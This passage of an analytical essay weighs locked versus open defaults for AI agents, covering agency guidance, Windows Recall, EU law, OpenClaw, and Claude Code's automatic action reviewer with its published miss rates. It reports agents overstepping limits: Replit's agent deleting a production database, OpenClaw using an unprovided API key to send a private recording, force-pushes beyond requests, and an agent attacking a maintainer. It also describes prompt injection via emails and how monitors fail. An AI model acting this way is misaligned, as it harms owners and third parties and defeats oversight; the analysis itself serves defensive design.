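The restriction to low-risk work is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The agencies open by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They later describe controls for high-stakes actions, including agreement among several agents followed by human approval. An organisation that obeyed the restriction would rarely need such controls. The agencies seem to be advising caution to organisations that they expect to go beyond low-risk work, and they do recommend widening an agent's access in stages. Until standards mature, they say, organisations should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

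Microsoft similarly advises developers to allow an agent no actions by default, then enable specific actions based on its role and the system's needs. It also recommends building several narrow agents and coordinating them, so that no single agent has broad authority.

### The settings of a locked agent

The table applies this advice to an office agent that handles mail and documents. The exact values are examples, and a maker could reasonably choose others.

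| Setting | Locked value | Open value | What the user loses under the locked value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No connections except to a short list of named sites | Any address on the internet | Open-ended research, and links to sites that nobody listed in advance |
| Files | Read access to one chosen folder, with changes saved as copies | Read and write access to everything the user can open | Work that draws on several folders, and tidying or editing files in place |
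| Connected accounts | None at first; the user adds each one, with read access only | Mail, calendar, storage and payments all connected at sign-in | A useful first day, and any task that ends in sending, booking or paying |
| Authentication | The agent's own identity, with credentials that expire after the task and a fresh check before high-impact actions | One permanent key, which several agents may share | Long unattended jobs, which stop when a credential expires |
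| Memory | Erased at the end of each session | Kept indefinitely and added to from any source | Continuity, so the user has to repeat preferences and background |
| Logging | A record of every tool call, which the agent cannot edit | No record, or one that the agent can change | Some privacy and storage space, because the logs hold the user's material |

The drawbacks differ a good deal from row to row. Restricting the network or the connected accounts prevents work that people bought the agent to do. Tamper-resistant logging and short-lived credentials prevent much less, and their main drawback is the engineering work they require from the maker. Locking is easiest to defend in those rows, and the agencies' wish for fewer settings also makes the most sense there, since few customers have a good reason, for example, to let an agent edit its own log.

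Another of the agencies' scenarios supports this point. An agent that installs software updates has permission to write anywhere on the company's machines. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If the logs had been read-only for the agent, it could still have installed every update.

However, the agencies warn that AI agents produce very large logs, much of them repetitive and loosely structured, in which reviewers may struggle to find what matters. A complete record mostly helps investigators afterwards, unless somebody also builds a way to search it while the agent is running.

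### A loosening guide for an inbox agent

Suppose that a maker sells the inbox agent from the earlier example in a locked state. It reads one mailbox, sorts the messages and writes draft replies. It cannot follow links or send anything, and it forgets everything when the session ends. Three entries in its loosening guide might read like this:

The email agent ships with three features turned off: fetching documents from links, sending replies without review, and remembering between sessions. Fetching is useful if suppliers send links instead of attachments, but it lets anyone who can email the company try to make the agent fetch a harmful file. The company should allow only named supplier sites, though this won't protect it if an attacker takes over one of them. The agent never opens programs it downloads, and the company cannot change that. Sending without review is useful for routine messages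 such as acknowledgements, which the agent otherwise saves as drafts. However, a hidden instruction in an incoming email could cause the agent to send company information to a stranger in the company's name, and the message can't be taken back. Sending should be limited to colleagues if possible, and a senior manager should approve any wider setting and review it every quarter. Memory is useful if staff keep repeating the same instructions, but a false instruction from one email could enter the memory and affect the agent's work for weeks after the email is deleted. Only staff should be allowed to add notes, and the company should check them monthly.

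Each entry gives a reason to make the change, describes the possible harm in terms a manager would recognise and offers a middle setting. None gives the probability of that harm, because the maker seldom knows it. The executive who is supposed to weigh the risk against the benefit can therefore at most put a number on the benefit.

The entries also treat each setting separately, although the danger often comes from a combination. If an agent can already read private mail and strangers' messages, switching on sending completes Willison's lethal trifecta, so the entry on sending should depend on what else the customer has switched on. But six settings with two values each allow 64 combinations, and no one will read a guide to all of them. A maker can test three or four combinations thoroughly and describe each honestly, which is a better argument for the agencies' templates than the one they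 give.

### Windows Recall

In a well-known case, Microsoft changed its AI feature Recall from on to off by default under public pressure. Recall periodically saves screenshots, analyses them on the computer itself and lets the user search for anything that appeared in them. Microsoft introduced it on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computer with a chip for running AI models. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Bows to Public Pressure, Disables Controversial Windows Recall by Default*, the feature was originally on by default, and users had to work through checkboxes to opt out.

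Critics thought Recall's searchable record of everything a person had done on the computer would attract thieves, and researchers soon showed that malicious software could collect it. Microsoft responded in June, before any customer had received the feature. Its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on during setup. Users would also have to enrol in Windows Hello, the system's sign-in by face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove their presence before searching. On 13 June, Microsoft withdrew the general preview planned for 18 June and decided to offer it first to volunteers who test early versions of Windows.

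Microsoft changed the default in less than a month but took much longer to rebuild the feature. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (September 2024) describes a design in which Windows encrypts every snapshot and processes it in an isolated area of memory that even an administrator's account cannot access. Access expires after a time, and the user must then sign in again. A filter meant to keep passwords and card numbers out of the snapshots is on by default. If the software detects tampering with its security settings, it restores their protective values. Users can also remove Recall from Windows.

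Microsoft disables Recall by default on computers that companies manage, and employees cannot enable it unless an administrator makes it available. Under the June 2024 rules, the administrator cannot start saving snapshots on an employee's behalf. The employer and the employee must therefore both agree, which is an unusually careful safeguard against loosening a setting.

Microsoft relaunched Recall in April 2025, and ITPro's *Third time lucky?* described the explicit opt-in and encrypted snapshots as Microsoft's answer to the earlier concerns. But according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, a researcher showed in 2026 that software running under the user's own account could still extract saved data. Microsoft replied that this was consistent with Recall's documented design.

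Recall's future is now unclear. Windows Central's *You won* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft considers Recall a failure in its current form and is looking for ways to develop the idea, perhaps under another name. In October 2026, reporters found that Microsoft was testing an app, code-named Project Pantheon, that stores only what the user chooses to save. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, notes that Microsoft has not confirmed a release and that nothing shows the app will replace Recall. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* found that the early reaction was rather negative, even though people would have to install the app themselves.

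Recall's early history supports the case for locked products. The open default drew attention to weaknesses that Microsoft then fixed, and people who never wanted a record of their screens no longer get one by accident. The effect of the opt-in on Recall's usefulness is harder to judge. A memory aid is most valuable for things the user didn't know would matter, and it cannot find a web page the user visited while it was off. The problem is worse with Pantheon, because users must remember to save anything they may later forget. But Recall also had a bad reputation and ran only on new, specialised computers, so the opt-in may not explain its reported failure.

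Pantheon also shows how one locked setting can distract from another setting. The test version strictly limits what enters the memory, but it includes a connection that could let other companies' AI tools read the contents. An attacker may care more about whether that connection is open by default than about how the material was collected.

### How far the law has adopted the view

The 2023 guide is not legally binding. The European Union has gone furthest in turning the guide's central idea into law, through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must deliver their products in a secure-by-default configuration and let users reset them to that configuration. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on different terms for a tailor-made product, which partly answers the objection that large customers have their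 own needs. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, with an easy way to opt out.

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, but the secure-by-default requirement does not apply until 11 December 2027. It will cover a coding agent that people install on their computers, along with any remote service the agent needs to work. It generally will not cover services that people use only through a website, which include many AI assistants. The Act also does not specify what a secure default is for a particular product. Each maker must decide that from its own risk assessment, so two makers of similar agents could ship quite different settings and both comply.

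Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. Makers must address attacks specific to AI, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 15 has no rule about default settings, but some high-risk systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires secure defaults. Those systems can satisfy Article 15's security requirements by meeting the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.

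Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

Britain has so far relied on voluntary rules. Its government published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI developed it into a standard, EN 304 223. Both apply least privilege to an AI system's permissions on other systems after a risk assessment, but neither has a fixed list of what must be turned off. Even a voluntary standard can matter, because customers can write it into contracts.

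The United States, whose agencies led the 2023 guide, has moved the other way. In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to buy software only from makers who attested that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 it withdrew that instruction and let each agency decide what assurance to require. The attestations covered how makers developed software, not the settings they shipped it with. But they were the main way the government used its purchasing power to support the guide's approach, and a maker that sells only in the United States now faces much less official pressure to lock its products.

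### Who should pay

CISA and its partner agencies say the maker should pay for security. They want makers to include several features at no extra charge, such as detailed audit logs and single sign-on, which lets employees use one company login for many services. They concede that this may raise development costs, but expect makers to save on maintenance and patching in the long run.

Someone still pays for security features offered at "no extra charge". A maker that once sold detailed logs as an upgrade may recover the lost income through a higher base price, so customers who would never have bought the upgrade help fund it. The seatbelt comparison supports this arrangement, since every car buyer pays for the belts. It works less well for costs that grow with use. A buyer pays for a seatbelt once, but an agent's logs grow with every task, and someone has to keep paying to store them.

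Another problem, raised in the Wiley analysis, is that the 2023 guide does not address how contracts divide responsibility between maker and customer. Large customers already negotiate this division and may accept more responsibility in return for a lower price or a feature they want. The 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed making software companies liable for insecure products, which would have given them a financial reason to ship products locked, but the guide did not go that far. Without liability, a maker bears the burden of a safer default, including complaints from customers whose work it interrupts, while its customers suffer most of the harm from an attack.

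Small makers have the strongest complaint, because a company with fifty customers needs much the same threat analysis and secure engineering as one with fifty thousand but has far less income to pay for it. The agencies acknowledge that smaller makers may struggle with many of their suggestions, and hope that the industry will make the necessary tools widely available. The Cyber Resilience Act gives small companies some relief, such as simpler paperwork and no fines for missing its shortest reporting deadline, but it doesn't excuse them from secure defaults. A locked product can be cheaper for a small company to build, because it has fewer combinations of settings to test, but it may sell less if a larger rival's agent does more on the first day.

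The argument fits open-source projects poorly because it assumes a maker with revenue, and many widely used libraries have none. The Cyber Resilience Act therefore exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Foundations that support projects intended for commercial use have light duties and face no fines. A company that builds such software into a product it sells must check the component and answer for the whole product, so the cost falls on the first business that makes money from the code.

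That seems a fair division, but it leaves a gap for agents. A hobbyist can download a free agent, connect it to a work mailbox and run it without involving any commercial maker. If the volunteers who build the agent ship it with open defaults, they have no legal reason to change them, and the hobbyist's employer has no vendor to ask for better ones. The volunteers might still follow the agency guidance, since locking a default often takes only a few lines of code, but they would then have to answer messages from users whose agent had stopped working.

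## The case for putting capability first

People who put capability first argue that an agent is valuable because of what it can reach, so each restriction takes away something its owner wanted. The owner loses that usefulness every day, while an attack may never happen. They also argue that adults who understand a risk to their own files and accounts are entitled to accept it, and a hobbyist who connects a free agent to a mailbox may have done just that. Restrictions can also push people towards using agents with fewer safeguards, sometimes without their employer's permission.

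### Herley's calculation

The economic part of this argument is older than AI agents. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people ignore advice about passwords and suspicious websites because following it isn't worth the effort. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it, usually every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Security professionals had tended to blame users' laziness or ignorance instead.

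If a piece of security advice lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and a victim loses H, the advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is worth less than Δp × H. Herley complained that experts usually checked only whether advice reduced the risk at all, which treats users' time as if it had no value.

Herley's clearest example is phishing, in which a fake website imitates a bank or shop to steal passwords. Experts told people to read the address of every site they visited. Herley assumed that this took a minute a day, that 0.37 percent of users fell victim to phishing each year, and that each victim spent ten hours recovering. He valued time at $14.50 an hour, twice the US minimum wage, and counted 180 million American adults online.

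| | Time per user per year | Value across all users |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up after phishing (0.37% × 10 hours) | 2.22 minutes | $96 million |
| Reading addresses (1 minute × 365 days) | 365 minutes | $15.9 billion |

Even if the advice had eliminated phishing, it would have taken users 164 times as much time as it saved. It would have broken even only if users spent little more than a third of a second a day on all their checking. Counting the stolen money hardly changes the result, because Herley estimated the losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, and banks generally refunded them.

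He added a note saying he had not concluded that people should ignore security. He thought experts should make their advice more worth following by dropping what was outdated and aiming the rest at the people most at risk.

The same calculation applies to an agent. Suppose an office agent cannot open links, so each worker spends two minutes a day fetching documents by hand, or more than eight hours over 250 working days. If a successful attack takes 100 hours to clean up, the restriction is worth that time only if it spares at least one worker in twelve from an attack each year. But if the attack exposes a customer database and the company loses 10,000 hours, one worker in 1,200 is enough. The answer depends almost entirely on how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do, and an agent's maker seldom knows either.

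Herley's argument is also about effort, so it is a strong objection to a setting that users must understand before starting, but not to a tamper-resistant log, which requires no attention from them.

### Ordinary users and closed defaults

In *Default Security Paradigms for AI Agents* (2026), Changkun Ou, an engineer who also researches how people interact with AI, makes a related argument about consumer products. Ou recalls years of work on business software, where restricting everything first and unlocking it later had become a habit that administrators, auditors and compliance staff all liked. The same habit immediately caused trouble in consumer products. People had to configure things they did not understand before they could get started, and fewer of them got through the first steps.

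Ou argues that every default rests on an assumption about who will take responsibility. In a company, an administrator sets up the product and answers for the result, so a closed default makes sense. A consumer has no administrator, so the platform takes responsibility, and an open default removes an obstacle.

This is one practitioner's experience, without figures, but it shows a gap in the case for locked products. Loosening guides are written for readers who can weigh a business risk and have a senior manager to approve it, but someone setting up an assistant at home has neither that expertise nor a manager.

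However, Ou doubts that the explanation still holds for agents. A platform cannot fully predict what an agent will do, so it cannot fully answer for the outcome. Users often don't understand what the agent is doing for them, so handing them the responsibility "becomes a formality". That is a problem for anyone who relies on informed people accepting risk for themselves.

### Aider and OpenClaw

Aider, a coding assistant that runs in a developer's terminal, ships without a sandbox. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and called such defaults "frictionless but incident-prone". They contrasted Aider with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which works in a container cut off from the network and which they considered safe but obstructive. Aider's users can start without configuring any isolation, but no sandbox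 contains the damage if a command goes wrong.

OpenClaw brought open access to many more people. It is a free agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, built the first version in an hour in November 2025 by connecting WhatsApp to Claude Code. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger describes sending it a voice message during a trip to Marrakesh, without thinking, although he had built support only for text and images. The agent answered anyway. The file had no extension, so the agent worked out the audio format from the first bytes and converted it. The computer had no transcription program, but the agent found a key for OpenAI's services and sent the recording there.

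Steinberger had reason to be impressed. Nobody would have thought to put those steps on a list of permissions, and a locked-down agent would have returned an error. But the agent had also used a credential that nobody told it to use, and sent a private recording to another company. The episode counts as resourcefulness because the agent's owner was delighted, but the same behaviour with a different key or recipient would be a breach.

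By early February 2026, OpenClaw had more than 145,000 stars (roughly, public bookmarks) on GitHub and had drawn two million visitors in a single week, according to Fortune (2026). People used it to send emails, summarise their inboxes, manage calendars and book flights. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* observed that when it couldn't do something, giving it better tools often solved the problem. Even the security company Palo Alto Networks, a critic of OpenClaw, acknowledges in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* that the agent needs access to files, passwords and browser history, among other things, to work as designed.

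Access was probably only part of OpenClaw's appeal, although the assistant needed it for tasks such as summarising an inbox. OpenClaw was also free, and people could use it in apps they already had open. Steinberger's own explanation for beating so many startups was that "they all take themselves too serious".

OpenClaw's developers have been frank about the danger. In January 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) called running an agent with command-line access to one's own machine "spicy". A month later, the developers described their software as "both a product and an experiment", warned that no setup was perfectly secure, and advised users to start with the smallest access that still works (OpenClaw, 2026). On their blog, they write, "We are not going to promise risk-free agents." They add that users own their machines and that the project should not pretend otherwise.

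Nor are the current defaults open to everyone. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, on an ordinary installation the central program accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and in most chat apps an unknown sender gets a pairing code instead of an answer. The openness is towards the owner. As OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains, the product is by default a personal assistant for one trusted person, with the sandbox off and commands running directly on the machine. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends the absence of approval prompts in this setup: "That is intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself." (UX means user experience.)

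This position is coherent, but a pairing code does not protect against prompt injection through the emails and web pages that the agent reads for its owner. The developers advise people to assume that the model can be manipulated and to design the setup to limit the damage. The default settings leave much of that design to the owner.

Moving to a safer setup is also a big step. The standard sandbox container has no network access, so an owner who wants limited access must configure it. Ou's observation that consumers cannot configure what they don't understand applies to tightening an open default too, so these people will stay with it.

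### Strict protection for people who ask

A maker can also leave normal use open and offer an optional, much stricter mode. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting. It introduced the mode for enterprise, education and healthcare customers in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode is for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and is "not necessary for most users".

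With the mode on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, and may not show images in ordinary answers. The mode turns off agent mode and Deep Research, which compiles reports from many web sources. Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, cannot use the network. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live connections to outside services and changes to connected apps where these conflict with its protections. In a company's workspace, administrators decide which apps stay available, so the protection there depends on their choices.

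These structural protections target the last step of a theft, when data leaves. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still reach the model and make an answer wrong. The mode also doesn't affect Codex's network access.

Lockdown Mode is not the default largely because it disables most of what makes ChatGPT an agent. OpenAI also argues that some users may be comfortable with the risks of connected features, and it believes it is "important for users to have the ability to decide". To inform that decision, it puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, including internet access in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the company offers labelled features outside its standard warranties, and people should turn them on only if they understand the additional risks. Users who turn them on therefore take on part of the risk.

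Herley recommended something similar, because aiming protection at the people in most danger spares everyone else the effort. This works only if those people know they are at high risk. A bank's security department can tell an executive, but a self-employed accountant with clients' tax records in a connected folder may have as much to lose and never open the security settings. Personal users can also switch the mode off for a single chat. That makes it easier to live with, but it lets them remove the protection just when a task calls for a risky feature.

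### Who bears the risk, and who understands it

Users who accept an agent's risks can consent only for themselves. An agent that leaks a mailbox also exposes the messages of correspondents who never chose to use an agent. The harm can even reach strangers who accepted none of the risk. Willison (2026) criticised an agent that had publicly attacked an open-source maintainer's reputation to press for acceptance of its code.

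Sometimes the user hasn't consented either. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes an analysis of an attack on Cline, a coding assistant that developers had authorised to act for them. The compromised assistant passed that authority to a second agent that the developer "never evaluated, never configured, and never consented to".

Defenders of open access can reply that drivers also endanger others, and the law makes them pay for the damage. That works for agents if victims can trace the harm to an owner who has the money. Defenders can also cite Herley's figures. Users could disregard phishing losses partly because banks paid them, but his conclusion holds even with the banks' losses included, since $60 million is tiny beside $15.9 billion. An agent's owner would likewise have to count the losses of everyone whose data the agent can reach. Two minutes a day of one office worker's time could easily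 be worth less than those losses.

Few owners are probably informed, either. OpenClaw's "skills" are add-ons for tasks such as browsing or reading files, and the agent decides when to use and combine them. A small mistake in permissions can therefore become serious, according to an article in Fortune (2026), and the average user is unlikely to understand the problem fully. Tencent Cloud, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud then made the agent easy for people without technical skills to run by offering one-click installation. According to flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, a hostile blog post, Steinberger said "the cat's out of the bag" when such people began installing it.

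Herley would answer that experts are poor judges too, because they talk about the worst case while users respond to what usually happens. As far as he could tell, every warning users then saw about a website's security certificate was a false alarm. But users learned to dismiss those warnings from long experience, and people learn little about rare disasters that way. A year without trouble feels the same to an agent's owner whether the yearly chance of losing everything is one in a hundred or one in a million.

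Experts quoted in Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) advise running OpenClaw only in an isolated environment with throwaway credentials. This would limit the harm to everyone, but the assistant could not read its owner's real mail, which is the loss defenders of open access complain about.

### The Replit deletion

Broad access makes ordinary mistakes more damaging, even when nobody is attacking. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database, the live database that an application's users depend on. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to overly broad sandbox settings that let the agent write to production systems during a development task. They see it as an example of limits loosening over time. People click "always allow" to get on with their work, and few products help them take the permission back. Only two of the 21 products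 in their review, OpenClaw and one other, supported narrowing an agent's permissions at all.

Telling an agent to be careful is a weak substitute for such limits. When the software condenses a long session to make room for more, a process called compaction, it can drop the instruction but would leave a file permission in place. Summer Yue reported in February 2026 that an OpenClaw agent had lost the original instruction this way (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

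The capability-first side's best reply is that the Replit case calls for one specific limit. A developer loses very little by keeping the live database out of the agent's reach during development, and with a recent backup, a deletion is only a nuisance. OpenClaw's developers similarly write that "Powerful does not have to mean blind, unbounded, or impossible to audit." This is a good reply, but anyone who accepts it also accepts that some restrictions prevent a great deal of harm with almost no loss of usefulness. They can no longer object to restrictions in general, and have to decide which actions to restrict.

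## The case for adjusting control to risk

People who favor matching control to risk would set the level of control for each action separately. They would let an agent do routine things that anyone can undo, such as editing a file when the software keeps earlier versions. They think a person or a program should check or block costly or permanent actions, such as paying an invoice or deleting a database, before the agent takes them. They argue that users waste attention on harmless actions if a product locks everything, and that the few actions that matter go unprotected if it locks nothing.

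*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent earns trust by performing reliably where people can observe it, and that people can intervene less often as it proves dependable. Large transactions and clinical recommendations should trigger human review automatically, while high-volume, low-risk work can run on its own.

### Harm and trust as separate scales

Adjusting control to risk depends on two measurements that are easy to confuse. The first is how much harm an action could do, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners break down into potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The second is how much trust a particular agent has earned for a given kind of work in a given setting.

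Trust in this sense is different from capability. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme from ExxonMobil that rates what an agent can do and what it may do on separate five-level scales. Capability sets only an upper limit on permission, much as an employee who could do a job alone may still need a signature. At the middle level of permission, an agent carries out multi-step tasks, but each action needs human approval, a way to reverse it or another way to limit the damage. The group expects most real applications to stay at that level or below.

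*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly does not classify a deployment solely on the vendor's claims about capability. An agent without a reliability profile is labelled "unprofiled", and the firm must then remedy the gap, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk.

Suppose an office agent has worked at a small firm for four months. The table places six of its actions on both scales, with invented but plausible values.

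| Action | Possible harm | Record at this firm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming mail into folders | Low: anyone can move a message back | Good: few corrections in four months | Runs freely |
| Draft replies | Low: nothing leaves the mailbox | None: the feature is new | Runs freely |
| Move old files to the recycle bin | Moderate: staff can restore them for 30 days | None | A person approves each batch |
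| Send acknowledgements to known suppliers | Moderate: nobody can recall them, but they contain little | Good: 300 approved without changes | Runs freely, with a weekly spot check |
| Send a contract to a new outside address | High: confidential, and nobody can recall it | Good with other email | A person approves each one |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High: the firm may never recover a misdirected payment | None | Blocked; the finance staff do it |

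The agent's track record affects the level of control only when the possible harm is moderate. Deleting files and sending acknowledgements are about equally risky, but the agent has a track record only with acknowledgements, so it sends those without approval and waits for approval before deleting files. It needs no track record to write drafts, because a bad draft has no effect until somebody sends it. It always needs approval to send contracts to strangers, however good its record, because the harm from one mistake could outweigh the time saved by years of skipping approval.

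The firm can also change how harmful an action is. Deleting old files would become a high-harm action if the firm emptied the recycle bin every night. Holding outgoing mail for ten minutes would let staff stop a mistaken acknowledgement. Adding a way to undo actions is often better than adding another approval step.

A record also has to be long before it justifies much. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent attempts, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n at the 95 percent confidence level, because an agent with that error rate would have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in n attempts. The 300 good acknowledgements are therefore consistent with one mistake in every hundred, which a firm might accept for acknowledgements but not for payments.

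*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes rules for moving an agent up and down the trust scale, one skill at a time. The agent cannot promote itself. Beyond the entry level, a promotion requires evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded decision by a person, but the system demotes the agent automatically when quality drops. The stricter rule for promotion makes sense, because a mistaken promotion can do real damage, while a mistaken demotion wastes some time.

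### How Claude Code's auto mode works

The fullest public account of such a system describes auto mode, a Claude Code setting that replaces most approval prompts with an automatic reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original version. Suppose a developer asks the agent to update a software library and "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a code project, some stored only on the developer's machine and others on a server shared with colleagues.

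The agent starts by fetching the library's web page. Before the agent receives the page, a probe scans it for text that looks like a prompt injection. If the probe finds any, the agent still receives the page, but the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request.

Ordinary code then sorts the agent's next actions. Reading and searching files need no review, because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because the developer can inspect and reverse them through version control. Most other actions go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Users can write rules that allow certain commands without review, but auto mode suspends the broadest of these, such as permission to run any Python program. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the reviewer.

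Now the agent issues a command to delete every branch on the shared server whose name fits a certain pattern. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no check, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the command passes, it runs at once. If it is flagged, the reviewer gets the same material again, with instructions to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first check, so the slower reasoning adds delay and expense only where there is some sign of danger.

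Anthropic's log of internal incidents contains a similar case. Auto mode should block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the action was irreversible and the user might have meant only the branches on their own machine. Under its instructions, the reviewer must treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and must read "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission.

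The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. Anthropic removed the agent's commentary because an agent could write a persuasive justification, for instance that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. It removed the tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

Anthropic also tested other combinations. When the reviewer also received the commentary and results, it did worse on overreaching actions. When it received only the tool requests, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the chosen combination is that if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer has no way to check whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

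After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without trying to get around the restriction. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user, which requires someone to be there to answer. In March 2026, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current version instead refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

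### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions and published the percentages below. The ranges in the last column follow from the number of cases in each set.

| Test set | Type of error | First check alone | Both checks | 95% range for both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3–0.5% |
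| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% | 8–30% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4–7% |

The second check reduces wrongful blocks about twentyfold but also lets through more than twice as many overreaching actions and about three times as many leaks. Anthropic accepted those misses in return for fewer interruptions. At a wrongful-block rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 500 checked actions would have about two wrongful blocks, and the agent usually only has to try again after each one.

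The 17 percent figure is the most important and the least certain. It means the reviewer missed about nine of 52 overreaching actions. If the true miss rate were 8 percent, roughly one test in forty of this size would produce nine or more misses. If it were 30 percent, nine or fewer would be about equally rare. The data are therefore consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent.

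That range accounts only for chance variation. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The cases also come from one company's staff, whose habits and systems may differ from those of other customers.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of code changes proposed for colleagues to accept). The agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the code's shared history, although the user asked only for tidying. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

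Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully read every request. It advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with it.

### How the default moved

Claude Code originally required approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic then added a sandbox that isolated the agent's tools, which let users avoid many of the prompts. But users had to configure each new capability, and any task that needed the network or the rest of the machine broke the isolation. Users could also turn off all permission prompts through an option labeled as dangerous.

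Anthropic released auto mode, an option between these two choices, on 24 March 2026 as an optional preview for Team customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called the old default "purposefully conservative" and said it prevented people from starting a large task and walking away. The company made auto mode available to all Claude Code users on 10 July, and made it the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans on 14 August. Enterprise and API customers still had to turn it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

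That exception did not last long. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) found on 12 November that interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Manual approval remains the starting mode for organisations that use the configuration for US health-privacy law, and for scripts and other programs that run Claude Code unattended.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites safety and output as reasons for the change. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, which suggested that many were clicking by reflex, and in the company's tests auto mode's reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did. At Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25 percent more pull requests. Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) reports that Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions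 than under the previous default.

The figure for added output is weaker evidence than it looks because these customers had chosen auto mode, and developers who give an agent large tasks may ship more code whichever setting they use. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the change. It sells the models that do the work, and customers who pay by usage pay more when an agent runs longer. In its announcement, the company says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours. Anthropic did publish its unflattering 17 percent figure, and it stopped charging individual and Team users for the reviewer's share of their usage, but it ran or paid for the main safety tests behind the decision.

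### Codex, Cursor and the agencies

OpenAI's Codex relies first on a sandbox and uses a reviewer only when the agent needs to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes defaults that give the agent no network access and let it write only in the active workspace, with the operating system enforcing both limits. Codex edits files and runs commands freely within those limits and asks for approval to exceed them. In OpenAI's documentation from May 2026, these requests go to the user by default, with an automatic reviewer as an option. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, choosing that option changes who answers the requests but leaves the sandbox limits the same.

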